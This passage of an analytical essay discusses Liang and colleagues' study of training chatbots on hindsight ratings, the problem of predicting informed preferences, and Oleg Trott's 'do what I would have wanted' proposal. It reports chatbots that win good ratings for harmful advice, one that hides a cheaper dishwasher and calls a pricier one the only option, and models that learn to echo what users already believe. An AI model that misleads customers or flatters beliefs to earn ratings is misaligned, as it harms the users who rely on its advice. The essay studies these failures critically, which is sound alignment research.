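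| True utility (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People liked the two chatbots about equally until they found out what they had bought. So immediate ratings can fail to distinguish good advice from bad, even when people have no incentive to rate dishonestly.

Even with hindsight, customers lack some information, because they usually see only the outcome of the choice they made. In one failure, a customer needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks. The chatbot trained with hindsight offered one for $950 and called it the only suitable option, although another suitable one cost $770. The customer would have been satisfied with the racks without ever learning about the cheaper machine. Training worked better when the simulation revealed everything about all the products, but customers rarely learn that much in real life.

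Outcomes can also arrive too late. Liang and colleagues prove a limit on how much the outcomes after step N can change a comparison between two ways for an AI to behave. If each step counts γ times as much as the one before, and rewards lie between r_min and r_max, the limit is

γ^(N+1) × (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ).

With γ = 0.9 and rewards from −1 to 1, the formula gives 2.2 after 20 steps and 0.09 after 50. For the smoker, the evaluator would have to look decades ahead. A simulation can do that, but the formula accounts only for outcomes the simulation leaves out, not for errors in the ones it shows.

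The RLHS procedure is response modelling, because the AI shows the outcome to a person, or to a model of a person, and uses their reaction. But the goal that Liang and colleagues define mathematically is belief substitution, because it replaces the user's beliefs about the world with the AI's. The two agree in their experiments because the researchers gave each participant a requirement to meet, so the outcome couldn't change what the participant was looking for, and because nobody had much reason to doubt a statement about a television's resolution.

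With other people, following the procedure might not achieve the goal. If the smoker thinks health authorities invent their figures, they might call an AI's simulation of their own lung cancer propaganda and give the AI a low rating for refusing to buy cigarettes. The mathematical definition would still count the illness. Leo would presumably give a terrible rating to any future in which he learns who caused the crash, even if the sailing lessons went well.

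### Predicting what an informed person would prefer

In most of these experiments a language model played the customer, so the results depend on how well it predicts people's responses. To check this, Liang and colleagues had 30 people judge each of ten shopping scenarios. The model preferred the same shop as the majority in all ten, and its purchases and other actions matched people's 95 per cent of the time.

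This result is encouraging but weaker than it sounds. A model that agreed with the majority in only 80 per cent of scenarios would still match it in all ten about one time in nine. Matching the majority also isn't the same as predicting an individual, which an AI that serves Fred needs to do. If 18 of the 30 people prefer the first shop, a model that picks it is counted as correct despite being wrong about the other 12.

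A direct test would have the model predict what each person will want once they know the facts, then inform them and ask. The study with 200 people suits this test because the same participants gave ratings before and after learning the outcome. Liang and colleagues used those ratings to compare chatbots, but the same ratings can be used to score a simple predictor. One that assumed information changes nothing would overestimate the average informed rating by 1.09 points for the chatbot trained on immediate ratings, and would be almost exactly right for the other. A predictor tested only on customers of an honest shop could therefore score very well without having learned anything about how people respond to bad news.

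The test is impossible for some people. De Font-Reaulx mentions a proposal by Earp and colleagues for predicting what incapacitated patients would prefer. These patients have the most to gain from a good prediction, but they can't confirm it. Researchers could test the method on patients who can still speak, but they would then have to assume that it works equally well for those who can't.

De Font-Reaulx also doubts that statistical prediction will extend to everything people care about. It works for music, where millions of people have listened to the same songs, but less well for highly personal situations, and there are no past choices to learn from when a technology or disaster is new. He would have an AI reason from a person's other values instead. He has never run away from a scorpion in his bedroom, but anyone who knows he values his health can tell he wouldn't want one there.

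Reasoning from someone's values suits belief substitution but isn't enough for response modelling, which also requires predicting which facts they would accept. A model could reason well from their values and still predict this badly, so we couldn't infer much about its accuracy at one task from its accuracy at the other.

### "Do what I would have wanted you to do"

A simpler idea is to rely on the AI's understanding of language to handle the problem. Oleg Trott's LessWrong post *Alignment* proposes giving a very good language model a goal in plain English, which is to do what a chosen person would have wanted it to do, "having considered this carefully for a while". Trott means the person as they were before the superintelligence existed. He thinks alignment is hard because people try to control something that can manipulate them, and an AI can't manipulate someone's past self.

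One commenter congratulates Trott on reinventing CEV for a single person, but adds that he has only described a goal and that someone still has to build a machine that reliably pursues it. Another objects that a model trained only to predict text won't obey the instruction, but will produce whatever text would probably follow it on the internet. Asked for the blueprints of a working fusion power plant, it should produce fiction, since nobody has real ones. Trott answers that one could just as well describe people as clumps of molecules following physical laws, and that attributing goals to a model is the same kind of charitable interpretation as attributing them to people.

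Even a model that sincerely tried to follow the instruction would have to decide what it means. In everyday English, "what I would have wanted" often means "what I would have wanted if I had known", as when the friend asks for orange juice but there is only lemonade. On that reading, the model should replace the person's mistaken beliefs with correct ones. But Trott's wording adds careful thought and no new facts, so it describes a form of response modelling in which the person reasons better about what they already know.

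More explicit wording would settle this. Suppose the diamond is in box B, the AI has looked inside, and its only other evidence is two scans. The table shows which box each of the two stubborn Freds would get under each instruction.

| "Do what I would have wanted …" | Sluggish Fred | Fred who suspects forgery |
|---|---|---|
| "… if I had known what you know" | B | B |
| "… if you had shown me the scans" | A | A |
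| "… if you had shown me the scans and I had thought about them carefully" | B | A |

Trott's phrase "for a while" also leaves open how long the person should think. A commenter on his post guesses that modest improvements, such as making someone twice as smart and letting them think for ten times as long, would change their wishes in a fairly consistent direction, while unlimited improvement might have no single end point. So the commenter suggests stopping at a moderately superhuman level. If that guess is right, the vagueness may be less of a problem than it seems.

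Today's chatbots are further trained to follow instructions, so the objection about predicting internet text applies less directly to them. But much of that training relies on human ratings. An evaluator who believes the diamond is in box A may rate a chatbot higher for handing over box A, and a chatbot trained on many such ratings could learn that "what I would have wanted" means whatever the user already thinks.
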